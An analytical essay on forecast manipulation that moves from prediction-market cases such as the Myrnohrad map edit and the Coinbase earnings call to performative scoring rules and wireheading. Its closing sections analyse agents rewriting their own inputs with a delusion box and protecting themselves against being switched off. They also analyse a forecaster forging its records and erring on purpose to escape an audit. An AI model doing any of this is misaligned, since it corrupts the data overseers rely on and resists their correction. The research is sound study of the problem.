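Traders staked $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of November 2025. Polymarket settled such bets using the online map of the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. The map briefly showed a Russian advance, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the possible profit at up to 33,000%, which implies a share price of about a third of a cent. Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town when the article appeared.

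The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that somebody made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map but doesn't mention betting. On 18 November, the institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. The edit is established, but the motive is a suspicion that rests mostly on the timing.

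The published times also conflict. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed the town's capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. in Washington). The institute dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, Washington time, at least half a day later. Either one account has the wrong time or they describe different edits.

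If someone altered the map to win the bet, this is a clearer case of record tampering than the Paris one, because it involved no physical change like warming the air. The town's colour on the map changed while its status stayed the same.

Rewording the question to "what will the institute's map show?" seems to turn the edit into steering, as it did with the thermometer. But the new wording is itself ambiguous. It could mean whatever appears on the web page, or it could mean the institute's judgement of the front line, which the page is supposed to display. The edit changed the page, but according to the institute it formed no part of its assessment. So on the second reading the edit is still record tampering. The institute has since made the difference visible to its readers. It puts a note on the map while staff are editing, and replaces it with another note once the map shows the day's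 final assessment. A market that waited for the second note would have ignored an edit that somebody made and removed overnight. (The institute "strenuously objects" to any use of its maps for betting.)

Some bettors suspect an earlier case. On 29 October, shortly before a market settled, the institute's map showed Russian troops in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, but two rival maps did not. This is much weaker evidence than the disagreement between thermometers around Paris, because analysts working from limited information about a battle will often differ honestly, while nearby thermometers should nearly agree.

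A record that depends on a person can also change under pressure. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. If a market was about where a missile had landed, and he had given in, the bettors would have tampered with the record. If the market had been about what his newspaper would print, the same threats would have been steering, and just as bad.

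### Words on an earnings call

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, openly steered the outcome of prediction market bets on 30 October 2025. Users of Polymarket and Kalshi had bet on which words would come up during Coinbase's quarterly earnings call, in a market worth $84,000 according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). At the end of the call, Armstrong told listeners that he had been tracking the market and then recited five of its terms: Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. Tangermann's *Coinbase CEO Pulls Up Predictions Market During Earnings Call* quotes him as saying he wanted "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call".

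He said the words, so any faithful transcript contains them. If we hold fixed what he said, his decision to say it has no further effect on the record. This makes it steering, whether or not he had placed a bet himself. It would still be steering if the question were about the transcript rather than the spoken words, because his decision came before both.

We also know what would have happened without the interference, since he said openly that he added the words because of the market. An executive who worked "staking" into an answer about revenue would have left no such evidence. The market was also a performative forecast, because its list of words reached the one person who could settle the outcome by saying them, and he did.

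The contracts were about words spoken, and it would take some evidence to show that their buyers wanted anything else. But this could still count as tampering if a trader followed word markets to learn which products a company's managers were thinking about, because the speaker made the five words useless as a measure of that.

Betting on inside knowledge is different from both tampering and steering. In July 2026 the White House announced the suspension of a teleprompter operator over allegations that he had bet on the content of the president's speeches, The Straits Times reported. Someone who reads a speech in advance and bets on its words changes neither the speech nor the transcript, whereas an operator who added a word to the screen would be steering the outcome. The insider's forecast is accurate under every reading of the question. The objection to the bet is that it is unfair to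 other traders or misuses confidential information.

### Verdicts and certified results

A thermometer can give the wrong air temperature. A jury can also be wrong about whether the defendant committed the crime, but not about whether he has been convicted, because its verdict is what convicts him. Similarly, an official who certifies the wrong winner of an election is mistaken about the votes, but that candidate has still been certified.

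An official act records an outcome if the officials could be mistaken about it, and creates the outcome if they couldn't. If the question is "Who got more votes?", they could be mistaken, so bribing the official who certifies the result is record tampering. If the question is "Whom will the official certify?", they couldn't be, so the same bribe is steering. Both questions are reasonable, since a historian might want to know who got more votes, and a company planning for the next government might need to know who will be certified.

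Even when an official act creates a fact, someone can tamper with the record of it. The scoring process usually relies on a court database or a news report, and a clerk or a hacker can enter "acquitted" in the database after the jury has said "guilty". This is record tampering if the question is what the jury decided. The verdict creates the conviction, so those two can't differ, but the database can still differ from the verdict.

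An official act must also meet certain conditions to take effect. A certificate with a forged signature doesn't certify anyone, so forging one falsifies the record of the certification. The overnight edit to the institute's map is similar, because whoever made it had no authority to do so. A certificate that a bribed official really signed is harder to classify, because it may have legal force until a court annuls it. If a question closes on 1 December and the court annuls the certificate in January, the candidate it named was still the certified candidate on the closing date. The bribe steered that outcome, and the annulment doesn't make the December record false. The asker would have been better served by a question about which candidate would lawfully hold office in February.

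### Questions that token holders settle by vote

Cryptocurrency platforms often pay bets through automatic programs. These programs can't observe events directly, so they need an *oracle*, which Mealha defines as the mechanism that feeds outside information into such a program. This kind of oracle is different from Armstrong and O'Rourke's question-answering AI. In one version, holders of a particular digital token vote on what happened, with one vote per token.

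Suppose token holders vote on whether a town has fallen. Holders of 300 tokens look at the news and vote "no". A trader has shares that will pay $20,000 if the result is "yes", so the trader buys 301 tokens at $5 each, for about $1,500, votes "yes", and wins. This is record tampering because the town hasn't fallen, but it can happen within the voting rules. The trader may recover most of the cost by selling the tokens afterwards.

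Chakraborty and Das's traders, Alice and Bob, also voted on the quantity they had bet on, but they were steering the outcome, because their market was explicitly about the average vote. A platform can make the token vote look the same by adding a rule that the correct answer is whatever the token holders decide. Taken literally, the question is then about the vote, so the trader with 301 tokens is steering the outcome, but that doesn't help customers who came to learn about the town.

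The clause does have a proper use when the facts alone don't answer the question. If soldiers hold a town's railway station and nothing else, reasonable people can disagree about whether they have "captured" the town, and a vote may settle the meaning as a judge settles the meaning of a contract. In such cases the vote partly creates the answer. But when the facts do answer the question, as when no soldier has entered the town, the vote only reports the outcome and can be false.

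Payments to voters can blur this further. If the platform rewards those who side with the majority, each voter does best by predicting how the others will vote. The truth is an obvious point to converge on, but so are the market price and the announced vote of someone with a large holding. If voters copy the price, the forecast determines the record. A contract that traders have pushed up to 95 cents could then settle at a dollar even though nothing happened in the town.

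### A system that predicts its own next input

Moving the question along the chain one link at a time eventually makes it a question about the record itself. Suppose a program at the rain station has to predict the next message that arrives on its own data cable, "rain: yes" or "rain: no", and the scoring code grades it on that same message. The message is both the outcome Y and the record R. P(R = 1 | do(Y = 1)) is 1 and P(R = 1 | do(Y = 0)) is 0, whatever anybody does, because Y and R are the same variable.

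If the outcome is the message the program receives, record tampering is impossible by definition, though scoring tampering remains possible. Suppose the program has the gauge disconnected so that it always receives "rain: no". It can then report a probability of 0 for rain and incur no penalty. Its forecasts of its messages are perfect, and its recorded accuracy equals its real accuracy. The same would be true of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imaginary device with which an agent rewrites its own inputs. Under the definitions, both cases are outcome steering.

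A small change makes record tampering possible again. If the scoring code reads a stored copy of the message from a disk, someone can alter the copy after the original has arrived. The limiting case requires the code to grade the message directly on arrival.

Whether the limiting case applies also depends on what the people running the program want to predict, even when two groups run identical programs. Engineers testing a way to compress traffic on the cable want to predict the messages themselves. They might complain that the program had made its own test trivial, but they couldn't say the record was false. A weather service that uses the messages as a stand-in for rain would say that disconnecting the gauge had corrupted its data.

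### Does the asker's purpose make the line arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that if putting the same heater beside the same thermometer counts as tampering for one asker and steering for another, the label seems to describe the askers and not the act. Even a single forecast can have users with different needs. A café owner deciding how much ice to buy cares about the air temperature, while an insurer whose policy pays out whenever the station reads above 21°C cares about the reading. If the policy is taken literally, the insurer owes the money even when the reading is absurd. Stuart Armstrong came to a similar view of wireheading through his example of the button and the government inspector.

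The insurer resembles a real person, Ruben Hallali, who was among those who reported the Paris anomalies to Météo-France. His firm certifies policies of this kind at the airport, and they pay out when stated conditions occur, without proof of loss. He was watching the station because money depended on its readings, and he still called the spikes "data manipulation". Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that errors could be dangerous. All these users wanted the station's figures to match the weather, including those with contracts tied to the figures.

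The sceptic's argument also confuses where an act enters the chain with which link counts as the outcome. Where the act enters is a physical fact that doesn't depend on purpose. People who disagree about whether the heater was tampering or steering can agree that it warmed the air at one sensor, left the air over the rest of Paris unchanged, and would not have moved a thermometer at the next station. Purpose matters only when they choose which link to call the outcome. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' definition of input tampering also depends on purpose, because it refers to an intended range of variation, so prediction scoring is no worse off here than reinforcement learning.

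There is usually evidence about that choice as well. A market's title is some evidence, but how the askers respond when they learn of the act is better evidence. If they replace the instrument or correct the entry, they were using it as a record of something else. Polymarket switched to another airport, and the institute removed the edit from its map. In the Coinbase case, nothing in the transcript needed correcting.

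The asker's purpose is a weaker guide when askers have never thought about the difference between the record and the real event, or when a platform generates thousands of questions from a template and nobody intended anything more precise than the wording. Experienced traders may also have read the rule literally. A trader who allowed a 1% chance that somebody would interfere with the sensor was forecasting the record, including a possible spike, like the forecaster who allowed for the faulty rain gauge.

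These are real exceptions, and verdicts and token votes add more, because an asker might sensibly want either the underlying fact or the official answer. The distinction is still worth keeping, but these cases are a reason to write down the question's purpose. The Paris rule could have defined the outcome as the day's highest air temperature in the city, and used the airport station's reading unless neighbouring stations disagreed with it by more than, say, 3°C. Under that rule, heating one sensor would have been record tampering on the literal question as well as the intended one.

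## How steering earns a good score, and whether the result is accuracy

A clearer rule doesn't stop a forecaster from changing the outcome, as Coinbase's chief executive could have done by betting on what he would say and then saying it. Most forecasters can't settle a question by talking, but their published forecasts may still change the outcome if enough people act on them.

### A forecast that changes its own odds

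Suppose a town is raising money to save its cinema, and a respected analyst publishes a probability p that the appeal will reach its target. People give more readily to an appeal that looks likely to succeed, so the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5p, which ranges from 0.3 if the analyst publishes 0 to 0.8 if the analyst publishes 1. The analyst knows this, has no other way to affect the appeal, and wants to minimize expected Brier loss.

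Because the forecast is performative, the analyst can't first work out the chance and then announce it. Announcing 0.5 makes the chance 0.55, and correcting the forecast to 0.55 makes the chance 0.575. Each correction brings the forecast closer to 0.6, which needs no correction because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson call such a number a *fixed point*, meaning a forecast that equals the forecaster's belief about the event, given that the forecast has been made. The cinema appeal has only one fixed point, so 0.6 is the only honest forecast.

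Reporting p = 1 gives a better expected score. If q is the chance of success, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q − 2qp + p². Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for q cancels the p² terms and leaves 0.3 − 0.1p. The expected loss therefore falls as p rises and is lowest at p = 1.

| Report | Real chance of success | Loss from misreporting | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
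|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

An analyst who reports a 1.0 chance of success instead of 0.6 raises the real chance from 0.6 to 0.8. The report overstates the new chance by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. But an event with a chance of 0.8 is easier to predict than one with a chance of 0.6, which reduces the expected penalty by 0.08. The analyst therefore scores better by changing the real chance, even though the report is inaccurate.

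Nobody has tampered with the record here, so the improvement in the score is an improvement in real accuracy. A client who kept a tally over many appeals would still notice the misreporting, because about 20 of every 100 appeals the analyst called certain would fail. An analyst who could also telephone donors might avoid this mismatch. If the calls alone raised the chance of success to 0.8, and the published number had no further effect, the analyst could report 0.8 and expect a loss of 0.16, and the tally would match the forecasts.

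A slope of 0.5 is a lot of influence for one published number. Suppose the slope is only 0.2 and the honest forecast is still 0.6, so the chance is 0.48 + 0.2p. The best report is then about 0.63, the real chance is about 0.61, and the analyst's expected Brier loss is less than 0.001 lower than with the honest forecast. More generally, when the best report under the Brier loss lies strictly between 0 and 1, it differs from the real chance by the slope times the report's distance from 0.5. In this example, the difference is 0.2 × 0.133, or about 0.027. If the honest forecast were exactly 0.5, an analyst with this little influence would do best to report 0.5.

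### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier loss, has the same problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some pattern of influence for which that probability is the only fixed point and yet another report scores better. This can happen even when the chance moves less than the forecast does, as in the cinema example, where raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the chance by only 0.05.

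This is not rare. If the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability is zero that a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring report. The town with an honest forecast of exactly 0.5 is an exception, and even a tiny change in the pattern of influence would remove it.

For yes-or-no events, though, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the misreporting as small as they like by choosing the right scoring rule. Each rule has a curve that shows the forecaster's best expected score at each chance of the event. The forecaster gains more by pushing the chance along the curve where it is steeper, and loses more by misreporting where it bends more sharply. The size of the misreport is the influence multiplied by the steepness and divided by the bend. Under the Brier loss, steepness divided by bend is the chance's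 distance from one half. With an exponential curve, this ratio is the same everywhere, and the designer can set it to any small number.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on a forecast near two thirds and only a few cents on one near one half. A machine learning system trained with this rule might become much worse at predicting events with a chance near one half, because its errors there would hardly affect the score. They also prove that any proper rule offering the same guarantee must have uneven stakes, which grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

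A nearly honest forecaster may also have several honest forecasts to choose from. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula they give for the readers' response has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier loss, an honest 0.1 and an honest 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09, so the AI would be indifferent between the bank probably surviving and probably failing. Some dishonest forecasts score better. The formula implies that the best reassuring forecast is about 0.03, with an expected loss of 0.078. The lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from forecasting that a run is certain, which makes the real chance about 0.95.

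An exponential rule would bring the forecast back close to one of the fixed points, but the AI would still prefer either the highest or the lowest, depending on which way the designer had sloped the curve. If it preferred the highest, it would honestly forecast a run with a probability of about 0.9. The client's tally would no longer show anything wrong, even though the AI had helped to ruin the bank.

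When there are three or more possible outcomes, such as the cinema appeal ending in success, failure or a sale to a developer, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even a nearly honest report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given limit on the forecaster's influence, there is a minimum error, and no proper scoring rule can guarantee that at least one best-scoring report is closer than this to the forecaster's belief. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to the influence.

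The geometry gives some idea of why. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, and the designer can let the best expected score climb steadily from one end to the other. With three, they form a triangle, and the best expected score forms a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep misreports small, the surface must bend sharply compared with its steepness in every direction, including along its lines of equal height (contours). Contours that bend this sharply close up into small loops. But the loops must all surround the bowl's one bottom, so those further out have to be wide, and the guarantee fails there. The problem doesn't arise with two outcomes because a line has no room for contours.

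### How large the errors were in simulation

Oesterheld and colleagues also computed the best-scoring reports under the quadratic rule, which gives the same incentives as the Brier loss. They used yes-or-no events whose probability changes linearly with the forecast, as in the cinema example, and tried many fixed points. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest misreport matched their theoretical limit, which is half the slope. A slope of 0.25 can therefore make the reported probability wrong by 12.5 percentage points, even though most of the event's probability doesn't depend on the forecast.

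They then generated 1,000 random patterns of influence over five outcomes, of which 948 finished within the time limit. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The middle half of the distances ran from 0.042 to 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the location of the fixed point mattered more.

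These are toy models, and nobody fitted the influence to real forecasts. A typical published forecast might have a slope close to zero, which would make the incentive to exaggerate tiny. But the simulations do show that large errors can arise without a contrived pattern of influence.

### Accurate because its author made it true

The analyst who telephones donors and reports 0.8 gets a good score, the record is correct, and the forecast matches the real chance. Whether or not this is cheating, the forecast is accurate, because accuracy is the fit between forecasts and outcomes, whatever produced that fit. A railway timetable is no less accurate because staff work to make the 8:15 train leave at 8:15.

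Philosophers have debated a version of this question about beliefs. Epistemic utility theory applies the mathematics of decision-making to belief. It treats a *credence*, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, as something like a choice, and values it by how close it is to the truth. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr tests the theory with an example in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can stop you from doing a handstand, and that your chance of success will equal your credence that you will succeed. If you are 70% confident, you will have a 70% chance.

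In the cinema example, only 0.6 was a fixed point, but here every credence is. The expected Brier loss of a credence n is n(1 − n), which is 0.25 at one half and zero at 0 and 1. You therefore make your belief as accurate as possible by becoming certain of either success or failure.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher whose work Carr discusses, accepts this verdict because only a credence of 0 or 1 guarantees a perfect match with the truth. Carr rejects the verdict for three reasons. First, you might have good evidence, such as past experience or a brain scan, that you are the sort of person who will be unsure in this situation, and it would be odd if rationality required you to ignore it. Second, the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, which makes a credence of one half look at least permissible. Third, it would be strange if the same evidence supported either certainty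 of success or certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

Carr concludes that following the evidence and pursuing accuracy are different goals, and that rational belief follows the evidence. For Carr, a rational believer fits beliefs to the world rather than reshaping the world to suit them. The confident yoga student's belief is as accurate as a belief can be, but Carr objects to how the student arrived at it.

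One of Greaves's own cases makes the pursuit of accuracy look much worse. Emily is walking through a garden and plainly sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If Emily's credence that there is a child on the grass is c, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − c/2. If she believes her eyes, c is 1 and each child has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her expected Brier loss is 0 for the child on the grass and 0.25 for each of the others, for a total of 2.5. If she convinces herself that the grass is empty, she loses 1 for that belief, but all ten children are certain to come out. She can be certain of that too, so her total loss is 1.

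Few people would call Emily reasonable for doubting that a child she can plainly see is there. Yet a forecaster scored on its total loss over eleven questions could do the same if one absurd answer would influence the other ten outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that Greaves's examples of knowingly adopting a false belief need several propositions at once. Their own result needs only one, and for the cinema analyst the same number incurs the penalty for a false report and brings the benefit.

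### Holding the world still in the calculation

Many philosophers have used accuracy to defend the usual rules of probability, but their proofs seem to conflict with these examples. Carr explains the conflict by comparing two ways to calculate expected accuracy. The ordinary calculation scores each possible credence in the world that would result from having it. The proofs instead keep the believer's current probabilities for how the world might be fixed while comparing credences. Carr calls the result *nonconsequentialist* expected accuracy, because it leaves out the consequences of having the credence.

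The cinema shows how much this matters. Take an analyst who believes that the chance is 0.6. With the chance held at 0.6, a report of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24 and a report of 1.0 has an expected loss of 0.40, so honesty wins easily. If the analyst lets the chance respond to the report, 1.0 wins with 0.20. (The first calculation makes the same assumption that McCarthy wrote down in 1956. Some scoring designs try to make it true, or to train systems as if it were.)

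Carr prefers the fixed-world calculation but thinks its supporters need to explain it. It gives sensible answers about the handstand, since any credence you start with passes its test. But it also scores a credence in situations where you don't hold it, and where the event might therefore have had a different chance. Someone who only wanted to be as close to the truth as possible would have no reason to calculate this way. Carr accepts this and gives up the idea that believing rationally means aiming at accuracy.

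The philosopher James Joyce, whose reply Carr also discusses, would judge the decision to adopt a belief separately from the belief itself. If somebody pays you enough, you might be wise to take a pill that will make you act irrationally, but what you do afterwards is still irrational. This distinction works well for the cinema, since publishing 1.0 may be shrewd even though it describes a 0.8 chance badly. It also works for Emily. It helps less with the handstand, because the student who becomes certain of success ends up with a belief that describes the new situation perfectly.

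*Direction of fit* better describes what has gone wrong. A surveyor's drawing and an architect's plan may look identical and both match the same building. If there is a mismatch, the surveyor should correct the drawing, but the builders should correct the building to fit the plan. A forecast is supposed to be like the surveyor's drawing. If the cinema analyst learns that a major donor has pulled out, an honest analyst lowers the forecast, while one who is steering might look for another donor.

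When a forecast matches the outcome, the match doesn't show which was made to fit the other, just as a building and a matching drawing don't show which came first. A steered forecast can fit the outcome. The objection is that the analyst used the forecast, or a phone call, to make the outcome match, while the client takes the number as a report of what is likely to happen.

### Predictions that can't show their own mistakes

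King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, apply the idea of direction of fit to public predictions. They define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that people or machines find credible enough to use, and that comes true because of how they use it. This is narrower than a fixed point, which is any forecast that equals the real probability after publication. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point but not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the forecast doesn't cause the sunrise.

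They accept that self-fulfilling prophecies are true predictions. Their main objection is that these predictions produce "errors without error signals". Normally, a bad forecast turns out wrong and somebody investigates, but if the forecast makes itself come true, nobody has a reason to look.

In King and Mertens's medical example, a test predicts that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome, so the doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies. The prediction was correct. But suppose half of the patients with a bad result would have recovered with continued care. If the doctors always act on the test, the hospital's records will still show that every patient with a bad result died. Doctors who take these records as evidence for the test will trust it more, and King and Mertens warn that they would be mistaking a lack of feedback for good feedback.

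A well-known 1968 school experiment worked in the opposite direction. Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual progress. In fact, they had picked about 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than the others. The size of such effects is disputed, and King and Mertens cite a later review that cautions against overstating it. But if the teachers' expectations did cause the gains, a list of random names became a somewhat accurate forecast. Anyone judging the test by its results would have wrongly concluded that it could spot talent.

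King and Mertens also distinguish two ways for a prediction to come true through its use. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well might set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more. Or the teacher might teach the same lessons but mark the pupil's essays more generously, which changes only the measurement of the pupil's ability. The first is close to steering and the second to record tampering, except that the teacher needn't intend either effect or know about it.

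Police patrols are another case of the second kind. King and Mertens imagine a software bug that makes a city's predictions of crime hotspots random. One captain rotates her officers through the hotspots without changing how many patrol each one, finds that the predictions fail, and has a reason to complain. Another captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime because more of them are looking. Her figures match the predictions, so she trusts the software more. If the data scientists feed those figures back into the software, its next predictions will be partly based on where the last ones sent the officers.

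Most self-fulfilling prophecies happen by accident, because the people involved treat something as independent of their forecast when it isn't. King and Mertens argue that deliberate ones are possible only while somebody doesn't know what is happening. If everybody knows that a "prediction" is only a means of bringing about the result, they say, it is no longer a prediction. The railway differs from the cinema in this respect because passengers know that the timetable is a plan and can rely on it as one. The donors gave more because they took the analyst's 1.0 for an assessment of the appeal. If they had known that the analyst chose the number for its effect on them, they might well have ignored it, and the chance would no longer have been 0.3 + 0.5p.

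### What the client asked for, and why

Suppose the newspaper's contract requires the analyst to minimize the Brier loss, measured against whether the appeal really reaches its target. Falsifying the charity's accounts can lower only the recorded loss. Tampering therefore doesn't meet this requirement, and the newspaper can object to it without explaining why it wanted the forecast.

An analyst who publishes 1.0 has an expected loss of 0.20 against the real result, compared with 0.24 for an honest forecast. An analyst who calls the donors first and then reports 0.8 has an even lower expected loss, without exaggerating. Both have met the target in the contract, and whether the newspaper has grounds to complain depends on what it wanted the forecast for.

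A printer deciding whether to order posters for the reopening only needs a number that matches the real chance, so the analyst who steers and then reports 0.8 serves the printer well. But the town council may be deciding whether the appeal needs a grant, so it wants to know how the appeal would do without the analyst's steering. An editor deciding whether to renew the contract wants to know whether the analyst is good at judging appeals, and a talent for persuading donors could produce the same score. The council or the editor could add a clause asking for the chance without steering, but they would then have to score the analyst against a chance that donation records don't show.

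## Wireheading and the predictor that controls its own inputs

The cinema analyst never touched the donation records, so every improvement in the score came from events in the town. A predictor that controls its own inputs can raise its score without changing the events it is supposed to predict. If it can decide what it will see next, it can predict that perfectly, as the program at the rain station could after having its gauge disconnected. Researchers first studied this shortcut in systems that pursue rewards, where they call it wireheading.

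The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) describes how a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain. According to Africa and Ting, rats did this compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as a number, so it could do the equivalent by overwriting that number.

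### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modeled this mathematically. An agent sends actions to an environment, and each observation it gets back first passes through a *delusion box*. If the environment sends e, the agent receives o = d(e), where d is a function that the agent chooses. Every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can later make it change one number or replace the whole observation. The box represents any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

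A predictor that uses the box is tampering with the record if its designers want forecasts of e, and steering the outcome if they only want forecasts of o. Ring and Orseau call the behaviour undesirable because the agent stops pursuing its aim in the true environment, so they clearly have e in mind.

Their agents don't know at first which environment they are in. They start with a prior probability for every environment that a computer program could produce, and rule out those that conflict with their observations. They then take the action with the highest expected utility over some stretch of the future. No real computer could carry out this calculation, so the model describes a theoretical limit, and whether ordinary training produces predictors that choose outputs for their score is a separate matter. Four agents differ mainly in what gives them utility:

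- The *reinforcement-learning agent* finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation, and its utility is that reward.
- The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of getting there.
- The *prediction-seeking agent* gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 whenever it doesn't.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* does better the less probable its whole history of observations was beforehand, because an improbable history rules out more of the environments it started with.

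Ring and Orseau call their results about these agents "statements" and support them with "arguments". They reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. The arguments are short enough for a reader to check.

### When a reward maximiser would use the box

Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the agent's average reward when it doesn't use the box. If the box exists, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't exist, suppose pessimistically that the agent gets no reward for trying. The expected reward from using the box is then at least P.

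Ring and Orseau assume the best case for an agent that leaves the box alone. It gets r if there is a box and the full reward of 1 if there isn't, so its expected reward is at most Pr + (1 − P). Using the box is certain to be the better choice once P exceeds this bound, which happens when P > 1/(2 − r).

With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that is 70% sure of the box can expect at least 0.7 from using it and at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65 from ignoring it. With an average reward of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Being good at the task delays the switch to using the box, but the threshold stays below 1 unless the agent's honest reward is perfect.

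The threshold is the latest point at which the agent would switch. If honest work yielded r whether or not there was a box, and writing a program for a box that didn't exist lost no reward, trying the box would be worthwhile at any P above zero. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure that the box exists as the argument requires. An agent that never found any sign of a box would have no reason to start programming one.

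The goal-seeking agent uses the box when faking the goal takes fewer steps than reaching it. Suppose the goal takes ten steps of real work to reach, but three faked observations would look the same to the agent. Because each step of delay halves the value, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1 in 2⁷, or less than 1%.

### Why a predictor would use it too

The argument for the prediction-seeking agent is based on how many errors it makes. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the agent's remaining probability, so an environment with a prior probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ takes roughly 100 errors to learn. Suppose the agent gives that prior to the exact world it lives in, and a combined prior of 1 in 2¹⁰ to all the worlds that contain a delusion box. It then needs only about 10 errors to become convinced that its world contains a box. After that, it can program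 the box to show the same observation forever and avoid the other 90 or so errors.

In this model the environment is a computer program with no randomness, so a predictor that kept observing it would eventually stop making errors even without the box. The box therefore prevents only a limited number of errors, whereas the reinforcement learner gains 1 − r at every step for as long as it runs. With real weather, an honest predictor would keep making errors. If the chance of rain is 0.6 every day and the predictor has to guess yes or no, it will be wrong on about 40 days in every 100, however long it observes. The box would then keep preventing errors indefinitely.

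The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, prefers observing the real world to using the box. It wrote the box's program, so the box's output doesn't help it tell one box-containing world from another. With the same priors as before, using the box can never lower the probability of its history below 1 in 2¹⁰, but observing the real world could lower it towards 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal agent that already knows which environment it is in, and claim only that it will not "consistently" use the box. They expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn its environment, and suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI.

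*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows a weakness in that suggestion. It puts three kinds of knowledge-seeking agent in a small grid world, next to a tile that produces random observations. Two prefer whatever observation is least probable, so they stop exploring and watch the tile forever. The third values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs. It learns nothing from noise, so it explores normally. Ring and Orseau describe their own agent as maximising the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its inputs, which makes it more like the two that got stuck. It would resist a box that showed it a blank screen, but it might watch television static forever.

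### How the two wireheaders differ

The reward is only one part of the reinforcement learner's observation, so the agent can set it to 1 and still see the world as before. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a human user, loses none of its ability to reason or take in information. Their predictor has to predict the entire observation, so it must replace everything it might fail to foresee, which blinds it to the world.

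The difference matters more when something can harm the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case they consider, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to give no reward. The reinforcement learner then has the same best strategy as an agent that cares only about keeping its own code intact. The learner gets full reward from the box as long as nobody interferes, and it can watch for anyone who might.

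The predictor has a similar reason to protect itself, since its own simpleton would expose it to unpredictable inputs again. But it can't watch for threats without making prediction errors, a problem Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". An operator who wanted to switch off a wireheaded predictor might therefore find it easier to approach than a wireheaded reinforcement learner.

I wouldn't rely on that blindness in a practical forecasting system, because it comes from scoring the agent on everything it observes. The scoring process at the rain station reads only one line in a database, so a forecaster could forge that line and still see the radar images and the technicians' emails. In this respect, it would be more like the wireheaded reinforcement learner than Ring and Orseau's predictor.

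A wireheading agent and a predictor that controls its own inputs would also forge different signals. Reward has one best value, so an auditor can look for a reward stuck at the maximum. A prediction score depends only on whether the record matches the forecast, so the predictor could do equally well by forecasting and recording no rain every day, rain every day, or the readings from 1987, if it has memorised them. A replayed year would have plausible seasons and wet spells. A perfect score would look suspicious, but the predictor could get a few days wrong on purpose and still score much better than one that doesn't tamper with the record.

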